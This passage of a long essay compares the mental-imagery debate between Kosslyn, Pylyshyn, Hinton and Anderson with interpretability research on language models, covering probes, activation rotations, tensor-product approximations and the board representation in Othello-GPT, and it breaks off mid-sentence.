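Several features of the array match how people describe their images. The array is sharpest in the middle and fades towards the edges, small drawings lose detail because they cover few cells, and filled cells empty unless the program refreshes them. The program rotates an image by shifting its points around a pivot in small steps. It scans an image by sliding the points across the array until a different part reaches the sharp centre.

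In a 1994 definition that Pylyshyn quotes, Kosslyn wrote that the space of a depiction "need not be physical" and can be like an array in a computer. The array's cells may be scattered around the machine, and how processes read them determines which count as close together or far apart. Kosslyn held that this functional space is enough for depiction.

### What makes two cells neighbours

An array in computer memory illustrates this claim. Many programming languages store an array with 100 rows and 100 columns, both numbered from 0, as a single list, with the cell in row $r$ and column $c$ at position $100r + c$. The cell in row 3, column 7 is at position 307. Its neighbour on the right is at 308, but its neighbour below is at 407. Positions 399 and 400 are next to each other in the list, although their cells are at opposite edges of the picture.

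The computer can fetch any of these cells directly, without passing through position 350 to get from 307 to 407. Those two cells are adjacent only for a program that treats a jump of 100 as a move down one row. Another program could read the same 10,000 values as an array with 50 rows and 200 columns, and different cells would be neighbours.

Pylyshyn poses a dilemma for the claim that mental images are spatial. If the claim is literal, and an image occupies a surface in the brain, it explains why scanning takes longer over longer distances, because anything that moves across a surface at a steady speed needs more time to go farther. But Pylyshyn thinks the literal claim is false. If the space is only functional, as in a computer array, nothing requires a scan to visit the cells in between. The theorist has to add that rule, and could have added a different one if the experiments had come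 out differently.

The same rule would work without an array. A program could store an image as a set of sentences about named places, together with a list of which names come between which. If the programmer requires the program to go through the names in between, it will also take longer to reach distant places. Pylyshyn admits that this model is ad hoc, but he considers the array with its scanning rule equally ad hoc. Both models become principled if they simulate a real surface, but then the properties of the real surface explain the longer times.

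Kosslyn's own program illustrates the difficulty, because it can draw an image anywhere. It can therefore also "scan" by erasing the image and redrawing it in the new position, which takes the same time whatever the distance. Kosslyn and colleagues call this a blink transformation. They suspected that people usually prefer gradual shifts because redrawing takes more effort, and their early results gave this some support. People who had to change the size of an image by redrawing it were generally slower than people who changed it gradually, and gradual scanning was faster up to a certain distance. The hypothesis is reasonable and testable, but it explains scanning times by how much effort each routine takes, which the array does not determine.

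The philosopher Kim Sterelny reached a similar conclusion in *The Imagery Debate* (1986). He found the idea that neurons could depict something intelligible, but thought Kosslyn had not given a satisfactory account of depiction. In his view, Kosslyn's model makes talk of mental pictures intelligible but loses its explanatory power as a result.

Kosslyn and colleagues made the functional claim testable by predicting that nobody can make the visual buffer four-dimensional at will, or make its different regions as sharp as they like. If the buffer has fixed properties that beliefs and wishes cannot change, theorists cannot assign it any property they like after the fact. People do seem unable to imagine a four-dimensional block. Pylyshyn replies that they may simply not know what one would look like, including where its edges and shadows would fall. The example therefore doesn't settle the matter,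 but it is the right kind of prediction because it concerns what the machinery permits, not what a programmer chose.

### Hinton's alternative to the array

Geoffrey Hinton, later a well-known pioneer of neural networks, wrote a commentary published with the paper by Kosslyn and colleagues. He argued that people don't need the array to do any of the things it is supposed to let them do.

In Hinton's proposal, an image is a structural description. Nodes stand for objects and their parts, and labelled links between them stand for spatial relations in three dimensions. Each object has its own frame of reference, which is why a square tilted by 45° looks different from an upright diamond even though the two have the same outline. To visualise an object from some viewpoint, a person adds information about how each part is placed relative to the viewer. They can then work out relations they never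 stored. For example, someone who knows how a lamp stands relative to a desk, and how the desk stands relative to a door, can work out where all three would be from a chosen viewpoint and so how the lamp stands relative to the door. A program would need the same information about the viewpoint to fill in an array, so he considers the array redundant.

The relations in these descriptions have continuous values, such as angles and distances. A mental rotation changes the angle between an object and its surroundings and leaves the rest of the description unchanged. Hinton could also explain why people zoom in to see details. Suppose the mind stores every position with an error of up to 0.1. If two parts are 10 units apart, the error in the distance between them is at most 2%, but if the image is so small that they are half a unit apart, the error can reach 40%.

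Hinton's main evidence was that people have trouble finding new shapes in a mental image. He asked readers to imagine two equilateral triangles of the same size, one upright and one upside down, with the tip of the second resting on the middle of the first one's base. People often find the diamond in the centre but miss two larger parallelograms, which are much easier to see in a drawing. Someone who thinks of the figure as two triangles can easily imagine them moving apart vertically but finds it very hard to imagine the parallelograms moving apart sideways, although an array would contain the same filled cells whether the figure is seen as triangles or parallelograms.

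This is good evidence that people store images with an organisation that raw cells lack. It is weaker evidence that they have no mental picture. Hinton granted that people can turn an imagined N on its side and see a Z, and *Reinterpretation in visual imagery is possible without visual cues* supports earlier findings that people can discover new interpretations of what they imagine. In Kosslyn's account, images also fade quickly, so someone might lose the triangles before regrouping the lines.

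Hinton's format is hard to place on either side of the debate. Its nodes and labelled links resemble propositions, but its angles and distances are magnitudes that processes change gradually. Hinton said he did not know why gradual changes should be easier than sudden ones, and suggested that the reason may be how the brain implements continuous variables.

He also mentioned briefly that the array could be improved by making each cell a small processor that can access only its neighbours, though he thought this would have problems of its own. This change would weaken one horn of Pylyshyn's dilemma. Information would have to pass through the cells in between, whatever the theorist wanted, because there would be no other route. An engineer could also put the processors in any order on a table and join them with long wires, and the machine would work as before if signals took equally long on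 every wire. The connections would do what Pylyshyn wanted physical distance to do. He could still correctly say that someone had to choose the connections, but for a brain or a trained network, the theorist does not choose them.

### Looking for the picture in the brain

Kosslyn's side also pursued the literal claim that mental pictures are laid out physically in the brain. The primary visual cortex is retinotopic, meaning that neighbouring points on the retina send their signals to neighbouring points on the cortex. Pylyshyn describes a 1982 demonstration by Roger Tootell and colleagues, who injected monkeys with a radioactive tracer that the more active cells absorb, then had them stare at a pattern of flashing lights. The researchers later found the tracer laid out on the cortex in the same pattern. If imagining something produced such a pattern, there would be a picture in the brain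 in a fairly literal sense.

In 1995 a team led by Kosslyn measured activity in the visual cortex while people imagined objects of different sizes. There was more activity towards the back when people imagined something small, and the activity was farther forward when they imagined something large. Seeing small and large objects has similar effects, and the team concluded that imagery involves depictive representations.

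Pylyshyn objected that the theory needs a larger image to cover a larger area. Kosslyn had argued that people detect details faster in large images because a large display is easier to inspect, and activity in a different place doesn't explain this. The objection is fair, because although a picture on the cortex would produce the shift, so could a system that merely used different cells for images of different sizes.

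He had broader objections to a picture on the cortex:

- People scan and rotate images in depth as readily as in the plane, but the cortical map has only two dimensions.
- Some people keep their imagery after damage to the visual cortex has made them blind, and people who are blind show most of the classic imagery effects.
- An afterimage, such as the spot that remains after a camera flash, looks larger against a distant wall than against a near one. A mental image does not change in this way.
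- If someone memorises a square of nine random letters, they can read a drawing of it in any order, but they find it very hard to read the diagonals from memory.

These objections count against the view that a picture alone explains imagery. They are weaker against the view that a picture is one part of a larger system that represents depth and meaning elsewhere, though Pylyshyn warns that each such addition leaves less for the picture to explain. He also says his objections would remain even if someone found coloured stereo pictures on the visual cortex, because other evidence would still show that people were not using them in the way the theory requires.

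In 2002 he could still write that nobody had found a map like Tootell's for imagery, but that is no longer safe to say. *Reconstructing imagined letters from early visual cortex reveals tight topographic correspondence* recovered the shapes of letters that people were only imagining and found that the brain activity was arranged much as it is when people see. This is much closer to the evidence needed for the literal claim than a shift in activity between small and large images.

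Pearson and Kosslyn (2015), in *The heterogeneity of mental representation*, declared the debate over. They concluded only that people do not always rely on propositions and can also use depictions. This contradicts Pylyshyn's null hypothesis, but it leaves open how often people use depictions and which of the classic results depictions explain.

Brain research has also continued to produce disagreements. Some studies find imagined content in the early visual cortex and others mainly in later areas, according to *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI*, perhaps because only some tasks need fine detail. Nadine Dijkstra wrote in *Uncovering the Role of the Early Visual Cortex in Visual Mental Imagery* that the role of this area was still intensely debated, and that researchers should ask how imagery involves it, not whether it does. One complication, noted in *A Systematic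 Review of Aphantasia*, is that researchers have found imagery-related content there even in people with aphantasia, who report having no visual images.

### Decoding a brain and probing a model

A brain decoder is a kind of probe. Researchers fit it to the brain activity they measure while people see or imagine known things, and its results need the same caution as those of a probe on a language model. *Working memory signals in early visual cortex* points out that researchers cannot fully guarantee that they have decoded the feature they had in mind. When people hold a tilted pattern in memory, they may shift their attention along its direction, and a decoder could pick up the attention instead of the pattern. Similarly, a probe on a language model can pick up which words occur together when the researcher is looking for geography.

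Brain researchers can train a decoder only on activity recorded while people see things, then apply it to activity recorded while they imagine things, which seems an especially useful check. *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI* reports that several studies have done this successfully. Because the decoders weren't trained on imagery, their success shows that seeing and imagining share some brain activity, but it doesn't show what format they share. Pylyshyn had already pointed out that vision and imagery might share a format that isn't depictive.

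The brain also has a map that researchers can chart beforehand by showing people spots of light in different places, so they know which part of the visual field a patch of cortex represents before they decode an image. A text-only language model has no retina and no such map, and researchers have to fit a probe to find the directions in its activations that stand for north or east. However, they can record every activation in a model and change any of them exactly. The nearest equivalent in people is magnetic stimulation of the visual cortex, which is much less precise. Kosslyn and others used it and found evidence that the area contributes causally to imagery.

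Even a perfect picture on the cortex would leave open whether its physical layout matters. The cells that receive signals from the visual cortex respond to which signals arrive and when, not to how far apart the sending cells are. Placing cells close together shortens the wiring and can affect timing, but if the cells could be moved without changing their connections or delays, the receiving cells would respond as before. Physical layout is a valuable clue to which cells interact, but a theory of imagery has to explain the interactions themselves.

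### A resemblance between relations

Roger Shepard had suggested a looser kind of resemblance in 1970. He argued that the mind's representation of a square need not be square, but should be more closely related to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash. He called this a second-order isomorphism, meaning that the relations among the representations resemble the relations among the things they represent. He and Susan Chipman asked people to judge how similar the shapes of American states are, once from the names alone and once from drawings. The two sets of judgements had much the same structure.

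Activations can easily satisfy this condition, since it does not mention physical space. It may be too easy to satisfy. Formally, a structural correspondence needs a map $f$ from internal states to things in the world such that

$$R(a, b) \iff S(f(a), f(b))$$

where $R$ is a relation among the states and $S$ a relation among the things. Take any hundred distinct states and any hundred towns, pair them off at random, and say that $R$ holds between two states whenever their towns are neighbours. The condition holds, and we have learned nothing about the states. This is Pylyshyn's complaint about functional space again, because whoever is free to choose the relation can find any structure they like.

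Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, applies a common remedy from the philosophy of mind, drawing mainly on Nicholas Shea. A correspondence counts only if the system exploits it, meaning that later processing responds to the relation $R$ and the system's success depends on how well $R$ matches $S$. For example, slight differences in colour among someone's neurons might happen to correspond to something in the person's surroundings, but no process in the brain responds to those differences. A frog's brain might respond to distances among its states that happen to match the distances among asteroids in another galaxy, but this match would not help the frog catch flies.

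Williams cites an experiment by Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick as evidence that language models respond to relations among activations. When asked for Poland's capital, a model answered "Warsaw" rather than "Poland" because certain layers added a particular vector to the activation. The researchers then added the same vector where the model was about to name a different country, and its output tended to shift from China towards Beijing and from Somalia towards Mogadishu. The addition had no effect in 37% of cases.

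This is fairly good evidence of an exploited relation, but not of an analog one. Being the capital of a country is not a matter of degree, so a model could pass this test by using one fixed vector as a symbol for "capital of". Exploitation therefore rules out arbitrary correspondences but does not show what the format is. The format is analog only if the relation that later layers respond to is a magnitude, such as the distance between two activations.

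The second half of the requirement is harder to test, because text has its own structure. Words for similar colours occur in similar sentences, so activations that match the colours may only be matching the sentences. Williams proposes changing the activations to fit either the structure of the text or the structure of the things it describes, and seeing which change helps the model more. The two structures differ in places. For example, writers may well mention Australia more often with Sydney than with Canberra. The closest experiment he describes moved activations for cities away from their true coordinates. This made the models worse at naming the country, but the experiment did not test the structure of the text.

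A model's training determines what counts as helping it. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone noticed, "Warsaw" would remain the most probable next word. Williams argues that this answer would still be a success for a model trained only to predict text. It could be a failure for a model also trained on people's ratings of its answers, since such ratings can reward truth.

### What the weights fix

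Pylyshyn's complaint was that someone has to stipulate how processes treat a functional space. In a trained model, the weights settle this before any researcher fits a probe. Suppose that the next step multiplies an activation by a matrix of weights $W$. Its results for two activations then differ by

$$Wh - Wh' = W(h - h').$$

So the step responds more to some differences between activations than to others. If $W$ keeps only the first of two numbers, the step gives the same result for (3, 0) and (3, 5), although they are 5 apart, and different results for (3, 0) and (4, 0), although they are only 1 apart. A researcher who plots both numbers will see distances that this step does not use. The step uses only the distances that remain after multiplication by $W$, so a researcher cannot choose them afterwards.

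This seems to answer the objection that a functional space can have any property at all, because a claim about how later layers treat an activation halfway between two others can be false. But that doesn't show that the layers do treat it as halfway. For instance, if attention gives two earlier words scores of 1 and 0, it converts these into 73% and 27% of the attention, a graded mixture. If the model's weights make the scores ten times larger, the first word gets more than 99.99%, and the step works almost like looking up a single entry. The same arrangement of activations could support either kind of step, much as a step could either count the ten yes/no facts about a town on a road or check them one at a time.

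The weights are also not quite what Pylyshyn meant by architecture, because training puts a model's knowledge into the same weights that process its activations. If developers trained the same design on text about a world with different geography, the distances between the model's representations of cities would presumably change, just as the pulses from his code box change with the language. By his standard, these distances would reflect what the model has learned. They could still be analog, because later layers might compute with them as magnitudes. But training also shapes how the layers use each quantity, so a model might treat dates as positions on a line and look up capitals one by one. We could then infer little about one from evidence about the other.

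## Anderson's argument that behaviour cannot reveal the format

The same arrangement of activations can support different kinds of processing. Anderson argued in 1978 that different formats can also produce the same behaviour if the processes that use them make up for the difference. He concluded that behavioural experiments alone could not settle the imagery debate.

Anderson took neither side. He thought the critics of mental pictures had argued badly. For example, they held that people need an abstract code to translate between pictures and words. But if translating between any two codes requires a third, then translating from pictures to the abstract code requires yet another, and so on without end. He was just as critical of the experiments that supposedly favoured pictures, because he thought their results were evidence for particular processes, which could run on either format.

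### Building a mimic

Suppose one theory holds that the mind keeps a point in some format and changes it with a process $P_1$. Let $f$ translate every state of this format into a state of another format, and let $f^{-1}$ translate it back. A rival theory can use the other format together with the process

$$P_2 = f P_1 f^{-1}.$$

The steps run from right to left. $P_2$ translates the state back into the first format, applies $P_1$, and translates the result into the second format.

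Imagine a point 10 units to the right of a pivot, turning anticlockwise 30° at a time. The first format could be a pair of coordinates, in which case $P_1$ is the rule

$$(x, y) \rightarrow (x\cos 30^\circ - y\sin 30^\circ,\; x\sin 30^\circ + y\cos 30^\circ).$$

The second format could be a list of two facts, DISTANCE(P, $r$) and ANGLE(P, $\theta$), which give the point's distance and direction from the pivot. Here $f$ computes $r = \sqrt{x^2 + y^2}$ and the angle, and $f^{-1}$ computes $x = r\cos\theta$ and $y = r\sin\theta$. (The pivot itself has no direction, so the example leaves it out.)

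| Steps taken | Coordinates | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (10, 0) | DISTANCE(P, 10), ANGLE(P, 0) |
| 1 | (8.7, 5) | DISTANCE(P, 10), ANGLE(P, 30) |
| 2 | (5, 8.7) | DISTANCE(P, 10), ANGLE(P, 60) |
| 3 | (0, 10) | DISTANCE(P, 10), ANGLE(P, 90) |

$P_2$ gets from 30° to 60° by turning the facts into the coordinates (8.7, 5), rotating these to (5, 8.7) and turning the result back into facts. A simpler process would add 30 to the angle. Either way, the facts go through the same stages as the coordinates, and if every step takes equally long, both theories predict that response times rise linearly with the angle of rotation.

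Anderson applied his argument to an experiment in which Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard showed people letters at various angles and asked whether they were normal or mirror-reversed. His image model stores the letter as a grid of filled and empty cells, turns it in small steps until it is upright, and compares it with a stored letter. His propositional model of the letter R lists six line segments, their lengths, the angles between them, and the direction of each main point relative to the letter's axis. Only the directions change when the letter turns, so the model can rotate the letter by adjusting them a little at a time.

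Kosslyn and Pomerantz had objected that a half turn should be especially easy for a propositional system, because it could reverse all the relations, so that right becomes left. Anderson replied that a program that works on images can also make a half turn in a single step, with no extra computation. Either model therefore needs an added rule that it rotates in small steps, much as Kosslyn's array needed one for scanning.

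His propositional model is partly analog, though. The 30 in ANGLE(P, 30) can be a magnitude that grows as the point turns, and a process that raises it in small steps depends on that. Anderson didn't see this as a problem, since propositions about physics often contain continuous quantities. But if propositions can contain magnitudes, the example mainly shows that rotation times don't require a picture. It is less useful for deciding whether the mind represents the angle as a magnitude, since both of his models could represent it that way.

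### What the argument requires

Anderson's argument that one format can mimic another applies only under three conditions. The translation $f$ from the first format to the second must be one-to-one, so that the second keeps every distinction the first makes. The inverse of $f$ must be computable. Any stimulus that produces a state $I$ in the first theory must produce $f(I)$ in the second.

A coarser list of facts would fail. Suppose the list records only whether the point is to the right of the pivot and whether it is above the pivot. Points at 30° and 60° are both to the right and above, so they have the same list. Rotating each by another 30° moves the first to 60°, still to the right of the pivot, and the second to 90°, directly above the pivot. No process that starts from the list alone can get both cases right.

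Anderson thought this would not save the distinction between pictures and propositions, because both sides generally accepted that propositions can hold all the information in a picture. He also argued that a suitable translation exists as long as both theories encode stimuli by "primitive recursive" processes, which roughly means that the amount of computation they need can be limited in advance. The translation can recover the stimulus from the first code and then encode it in the second format. He found it hard to imagine a brain process more powerful than a primitive recursive one.

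Matching response times requires a further assumption. If $P_2$ actually translates back, applies $P_1$ and translates again, it does more work than $P_1$, so the second system must be fast enough to finish all of it in the time the first takes for $P_1$ alone. Anderson accepted that knowledge of the brain's hardware might rule this out, but said that nobody knew enough about the hardware.

Anderson concluded that psychologists could not establish whether a representation is pictorial or propositional, "barring decisive physiological data". He thought it would be unreasonable to keep doubting that a representation was pictorial if someone looked at a working brain and saw a grid of cells in the pattern of the imagined object. The evidence available in 1978 was much less direct. Researchers had found that the right half of the brain is better at spatial tasks and the left half at verbal ones,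 but the two halves might be running different processes on the same format. One experiment suggested this, because people who had memorised faces under the same conditions showed an advantage for the right half in easy comparisons and for the left half in difficult ones.

Anderson also thought that simplicity and efficiency might reveal how many formats people use, but not what those formats are like. The two criteria could even favour different numbers, since a single propositional format would make for the simplest theory but several formats might be more efficient. The programming language LISP at first had only lists, and its users later added arrays and strings because lists handled some kinds of information inefficiently. Anderson found it plausible that people had acquired several formats for the same reason.

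Anderson did not think psychologists should give up on theories of imagery. A model that fits the data may have many equivalents, but experiments can still prove it and all its equivalents wrong.

### Two critics and a reply

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem did not support the conclusions. He listed, among other fallacies, the assumption that an invertible function connects the corresponding states of rival theories. He also denied that propositional models are as credible as image models merely because they can account for the data behind them. He held that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively.

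Such a difference could show up in people's errors. If someone misremembers the coordinates of the rotating point by half a unit, the error is the same size wherever the point is. If they misremember its angle by 3°, a point 10 units from the pivot moves by about half a unit, while a point 1 unit away moves by only a twentieth of a unit. People's mistakes could therefore favour one theory over the other. A defender of the angle theory can still match whatever errors the coordinates would have produced, but only by assuming that errors in angle are about ten times as large for a point that is ten times closer. The defender then has to explain that pattern, which follows naturally from the coordinate theory.

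Pylyshyn published his criticism in 1979 and returned to the dispute in a later talk. In *Rules and Representations*, Pylyshyn (1988) imagines two theories that predict people's response times equally well. One calculates the times from an equation, while in the other the times correspond to the number of operations the process performs. He expects nearly all psychologists to prefer the second theory because they want to know how people arrive at their responses. He calls two systems strongly equivalent only if they use the same algorithm, data structures and basic operations, and weakly equivalent if they merely turn the same inputs into the same outputs.

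Pylyshyn also distinguishes what a theory claims from how anyone could test it. Two theories may fit all the available evidence and still make different claims, so a test that separates them may not exist yet.

In a footnote, he allows that one system can emulate another's basic operations and then run its algorithm, but says strong equivalence then holds only for the emulated system. This seems to apply to $P_2$, which turns the facts into coordinates before it rotates anything, so coordinates appear in the middle of every step. The mimic that the proof guarantees therefore contains the format it was supposed to replace. Adding 30 to the angle avoids this, but the proof does not guarantee that such a shortcut always exists.

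Anderson answered both critics in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979), having dealt with some of these points a year earlier. He offered the formula only as proof that a mimic exists, and said he had always found a simpler one in practice. If the roundabout version were ever the simplest, he would count that against the theory. He also expected the objection that one theory had predicted a result while the other had only been adjusted to fit it. He answered that such predictions depend on assumptions about processes, so a successful prediction supports the representation and the process together.

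Anderson's argument is fair if the question is about formats alone. But it allows experiments to favour one format over another once researchers agree on which processes are plausible, and much of the imagery debate was about which processes those are.

### What access to a network adds

According to *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, choosing between programs that behave identically requires indirect evidence about the states between input and output. But researchers can record those states directly in a language model, and they also know every weight. If one layer holds a list of facts and a later one turns it into coordinates, they can in principle find both the list and the coordinates.

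This is far more than Anderson expected to get from brains, but researchers still have to decide how to describe the states they find. Just as someone could shuffle the numbers in every activation and adjust the weights to match, they could replace every activation $h$ with $Qh$, where $Q$ is a rotation, and replace each matrix of weights $W$ that reads it with $WQ^\top$. Since $Q^\top$ reverses the rotation,

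$$(WQ^\top)(Qh) = Wh.$$

If they also rotate everything the layers add to the residual stream, the network behaves as before, although nearly every number inside it may have changed. This is the mimicry construction again, with $Q$ as the translation.

Most transformers normalise each activation before a layer uses it, which complicates the rotation. Dividing an activation by its length causes no problem, because rotation preserves length. But some models also subtract the average of the activation's numbers, and many multiply each number by its own learned factor. These steps depend on the individual numbers, so the behaviour stays the same only if someone adjusts for them too.

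Rotating the activations hardly matters for the question of maps, because it preserves every distance between them, and a probe with its weights rotated to match works as well as before. Stretching all activations in one direction would change the distances, but shrinking the weights that read this direction to match would keep the next step's results the same. Normalisation usually prevents the shrunken weights from cancelling the stretch, because stretching changes an activation's length.

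Full access therefore shows which states occur and what later layers do with them, but a researcher could describe the same states as coordinates or as facts. According to Pylyshyn, a system explicitly encodes a symbolic expression, rather than just being conveniently described by it, only if some mapping from symbols to physical properties preserves the expression's structure. The state for "A and B", for example, must consist of the state for A and the state for B in some fixed physical relation. Planets conform to rules that people can write down, but nobody thinks they do so by using an inner copy of the rules.

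### Replacing activations with sums of symbols

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, test something close to this condition. They treat a sentence as a set of fillers in roles. In "cats chase dogs", the word "cats" fills the role of subject and "dogs" the role of object. Each filler has a vector $u$ and each role a vector $r$, and the two combine by the tensor product, which multiplies every number in one by every number in the other. If "cats" is (2, 1) and the subject role is (1, 3), then "cats as subject" is the four products 2, 6, 1 and 3. If the object role is (2, 0), "cats as object" is 4, 0, 2 and 0. A plain sum of word vectors would be the same for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", but a sum of these products differs:

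$$h \approx A\Big(\sum_i u_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b.$$

The matrix $A$ and the constant $b$ convert the sum into a vector of the same size as the network's activation $h$.

McCoy and colleagues first choose which fillers and roles to try. They then fit the vectors, $A$, and $b$ to approximate the activations as closely as possible. Finally, they replace the activations with these approximations, run the rest of the network and count how often it still gives the right output.

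They began with small networks that had learned to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends, the networks were right over 99% of the time on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of task and network design, and 97.3% of the time in the other. Giving all letters the same role worked badly. Roles based on a letter's neighbours also did worse than positional roles, even though there were 729 of them and only 21 positional roles, so the method's success is not simply due to having more numbers to fit.

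Their most demanding test used GPT-OSS-20b, an openly released model from OpenAI, on arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python programs and three grammatical tasks. They replaced the activations in all 25 layers for every part of the input that varied between problems. With roles designed for each task, average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the model's original accuracy.

They could also edit part of an activation by subtracting one combination of filler and role and adding another. For example, they gave the model −2 + 3 × −4 and changed the 3 to an 8 in the activation, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this kind worked 97.8% of the time. When the model had to put a sentence into the present tense, they moved an adjective from the object to the subject with 98% success. The average over 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%.

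### A symbolic format or a successful mimic?

In Anderson's construction, a new process makes up for the new format. McCoy and colleagues' results are not mimicry in this sense, because they did not change the computation that reads the activations and produces the answer. That computation worked almost as well with their approximations, and its answers usually changed as expected when they swapped one part for another. This is good evidence that the activations have parts that the model uses. A critic could object that a sum does not contain its parts as a sentence contains its words, since 7 is 3 + 4 but also 5 + 2. The swaps partly answer this objection, because they show that one particular way of dividing the sum predicts what the model will do.

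The model might still have an unrelated code for every combination, so that "scientist as subject" had nothing in common with "scientist as object". To check this, McCoy and colleagues fitted the equation without some of the combinations, then tested it on those. In all the GPT-OSS tasks except arithmetic, five of the six, the equation did much better on examples with several new combinations than random placement of the unfamiliar items would have done.

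However, they replaced vectors with similar vectors, so the experiment did not compare a symbolic format with an analog one. It also did not identify the exact code. McCoy and colleagues point out that a scheme that counts positions from both ends would also fit a network that counts only from the start, and that their equation covers all the major schemes for encoding symbols in vectors.

One result suggests that the approximations differ importantly from the activations. McCoy and colleagues trained a decoder to reconstruct whole sentences from the activation at the full stop. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, it reconstructed 71% of complex sentences exactly from the real activations and 96% from the approximations. They take this to mean that the model implements a symbolic structure imperfectly, and they expect neural networks in general to be only approximately symbolic. They may be right,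 but they built the approximations from the correct words and positions, which could have restored details that were faint in the activations. The approximations could also leave out graded information that a task with right and wrong answers does not need.

For the question of maps, the most important limitation is that the method gives each filler its own vector and lets the fit put that vector anywhere. A network that stores one of eleven towns on a road would pass with a single role, "position", and one vector per town, whether it stored the position as one number, as ten yes/no facts or as a separate symbol for each town. Likewise, the method could fit the numbers from −9 to 9 whether their vectors lay in order along a line or were as unrelated as arbitrary names. McCoy and colleagues note that the formalism also allows continuous and blended fillers, but they used only separate ones.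 A useful test would be to replace the 8 in −2 + 8 × −4 with a vector halfway between those for 2 and 4. If the model treats the numbers as magnitudes, it should answer −14, whereas −10 or −18 would suggest that it had treated the blend as 2 or 4.

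## The board inside Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT is a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Nobody showed it a board, but researchers can read a board position from its activations and change that position by editing them. Othello suits this research because a short program can compute the exact position after any sequence of moves, so researchers know what a probe should find and which moves should become legal after an edit.

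### A network that reads only moves

Othello players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, which starts with two black and two white discs in the middle. Each new disc has to trap at least one opposing disc along a row, column or diagonal between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) reports an average of 2.2 flipped discs per move, so a record of who played where soon differs from the actual board.

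*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) gave the network only the names of squares in order of play. The network has eight layers, and its activations contain 512 numbers. Its vocabulary is the 60 squares that start empty. The vectors for these squares were random before training, so the network started with no information that C4 is next to B4, or that there is a board at all. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

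Othello-GPT could not have predicted legal moves by memorising games. Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that open with C5, which removed a quarter of the possible games, and that copy's top prediction was still legal all but 0.02% of the time.

### Black and white, mine and theirs

Li and colleagues first trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27% they got wrong on an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer, which can compute more than a weighted sum, got as few as 1.7% wrong, but on the untrained network it did hardly better than a linear probe. They concluded that the trained network represents the board nonlinearly.

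Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because of their labels. Othello-GPT codes a disc by whether it belongs to the player who moves next. A black disc is "mine" when Black is about to move and "theirs" one move later, even if it hasn't been flipped. With squares relabelled as mine, theirs or empty, linear probes got up to 99.6% of them right, compared with 75% under the old labels.

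The arithmetic is simple. Let $m$ be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and let $p$ be 1 when Black moves next and −1 when White does. A disc is black when $mp = 1$. A linear probe that reads these two numbers computes

$$am + bp + c.$$

The linear probe's outputs for the two black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to $2c$, and so do its outputs for the two white cases. The probe therefore can't give both black cases a higher output than both white ones, whatever weights it uses. The nonlinear probe succeeded because its hidden layer can compute the product.

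So the two groups had found the same board. Whether a representation counts as linear depends on what the researcher trains the probe to predict. Nanda and colleagues imagine a neuron that stores the square of a distance. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly but distance squared linearly, and distance squared may be the more natural quantity if the network is computing gravity.

### One edit, step by step

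An edit made after the first move illustrates these experiments. The letter gives a square's row and the number its column. At the start, D4 and E5 are black, and D5 and E4 are white. Black plays C5, which traps the white disc on D5 between C5 and E5, so D5 turns black. White's only remaining disc is on E4.

The network has now read one token, "C5", and predicts White's reply from the activation at that token. Since White moves next, the activation should represent D5 as "theirs". To change this, a researcher adds the probe's direction for "D5 is mine" to the activation at each layer. The token and the network's weights stay the same. If the later layers use the represented board to choose moves, their predictions should change as the rules require:

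| | D5 | Legal moves for White |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | black ("theirs") | C4, C6, E6 |
| After the edit | white ("mine") | B5, C4, D3, E6, F5 |

C6 is no longer legal because it relied on trapping the disc on D5. B5, D3 and F5 become legal because each now traps a black disc against the white one on D5. If the edit had no effect, the predictions would contain four errors, one for including C6 and three for leaving out the new moves.

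Nanda and colleagues tried 1,000 edits on partly played games, counting errors in much the same way. When they flipped a disc, the network averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 if its predictions had not changed. When they erased a disc, it averaged 0.02. Li and colleagues had obtained similar results with a more laborious method, adjusting the activation bit by bit until their nonlinear probe decoded the new board. Li and colleagues' edits also worked for positions that no legal game can reach, averaging 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 for unchanged predictions. If the network had learned only which moves tend to follow which others, there would be no reason to expect it to predict legal moves from those positions.

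The edit covers several layers because a later layer can undo a change made in only one. In one case that Li and colleagues show, the next layer reversed their change to the disc on C4, presumably because it still had access to the earlier moves. The change held when they repeated the edit in later layers. Starting too late also failed, because too few layers were left to compute the new legal moves.

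Probes alone would not have shown that the network uses the board. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained a single-layer network that played legal moves about 95% of the time. Their probes recovered the board from it about as well as from the first layer of larger networks, but edits showed that it did not use this information to choose moves, whereas a four-layer network did. For the full Othello-GPT, the edits are good evidence of a board state that affects its predictions. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the probing to several other language models, and Chawla and colleagues count this work as a replication.

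### A board on which no disc flips

The list of moves already reveals much of the board, such as which squares are occupied and who first played on each. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how much, using a baseline that is given only whether anyone has played on each square, which player did and how many moves ago. This amounts to a board on which no disc ever flips. In the example above, it would show D5 as still white after Black's first move and get every other square right.

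This baseline is the floor. It gets 80% of squares right with the labels black, white and empty, and 81% with mine, theirs and empty, whereas always guessing "empty" gets 46%. Much of its success comes from knowing which squares are empty, and on occupied squares it is right only about 65% of the time. Since the moves completely determine the board, the highest possible score is 1, and the share of the remaining room that a probe recovers is

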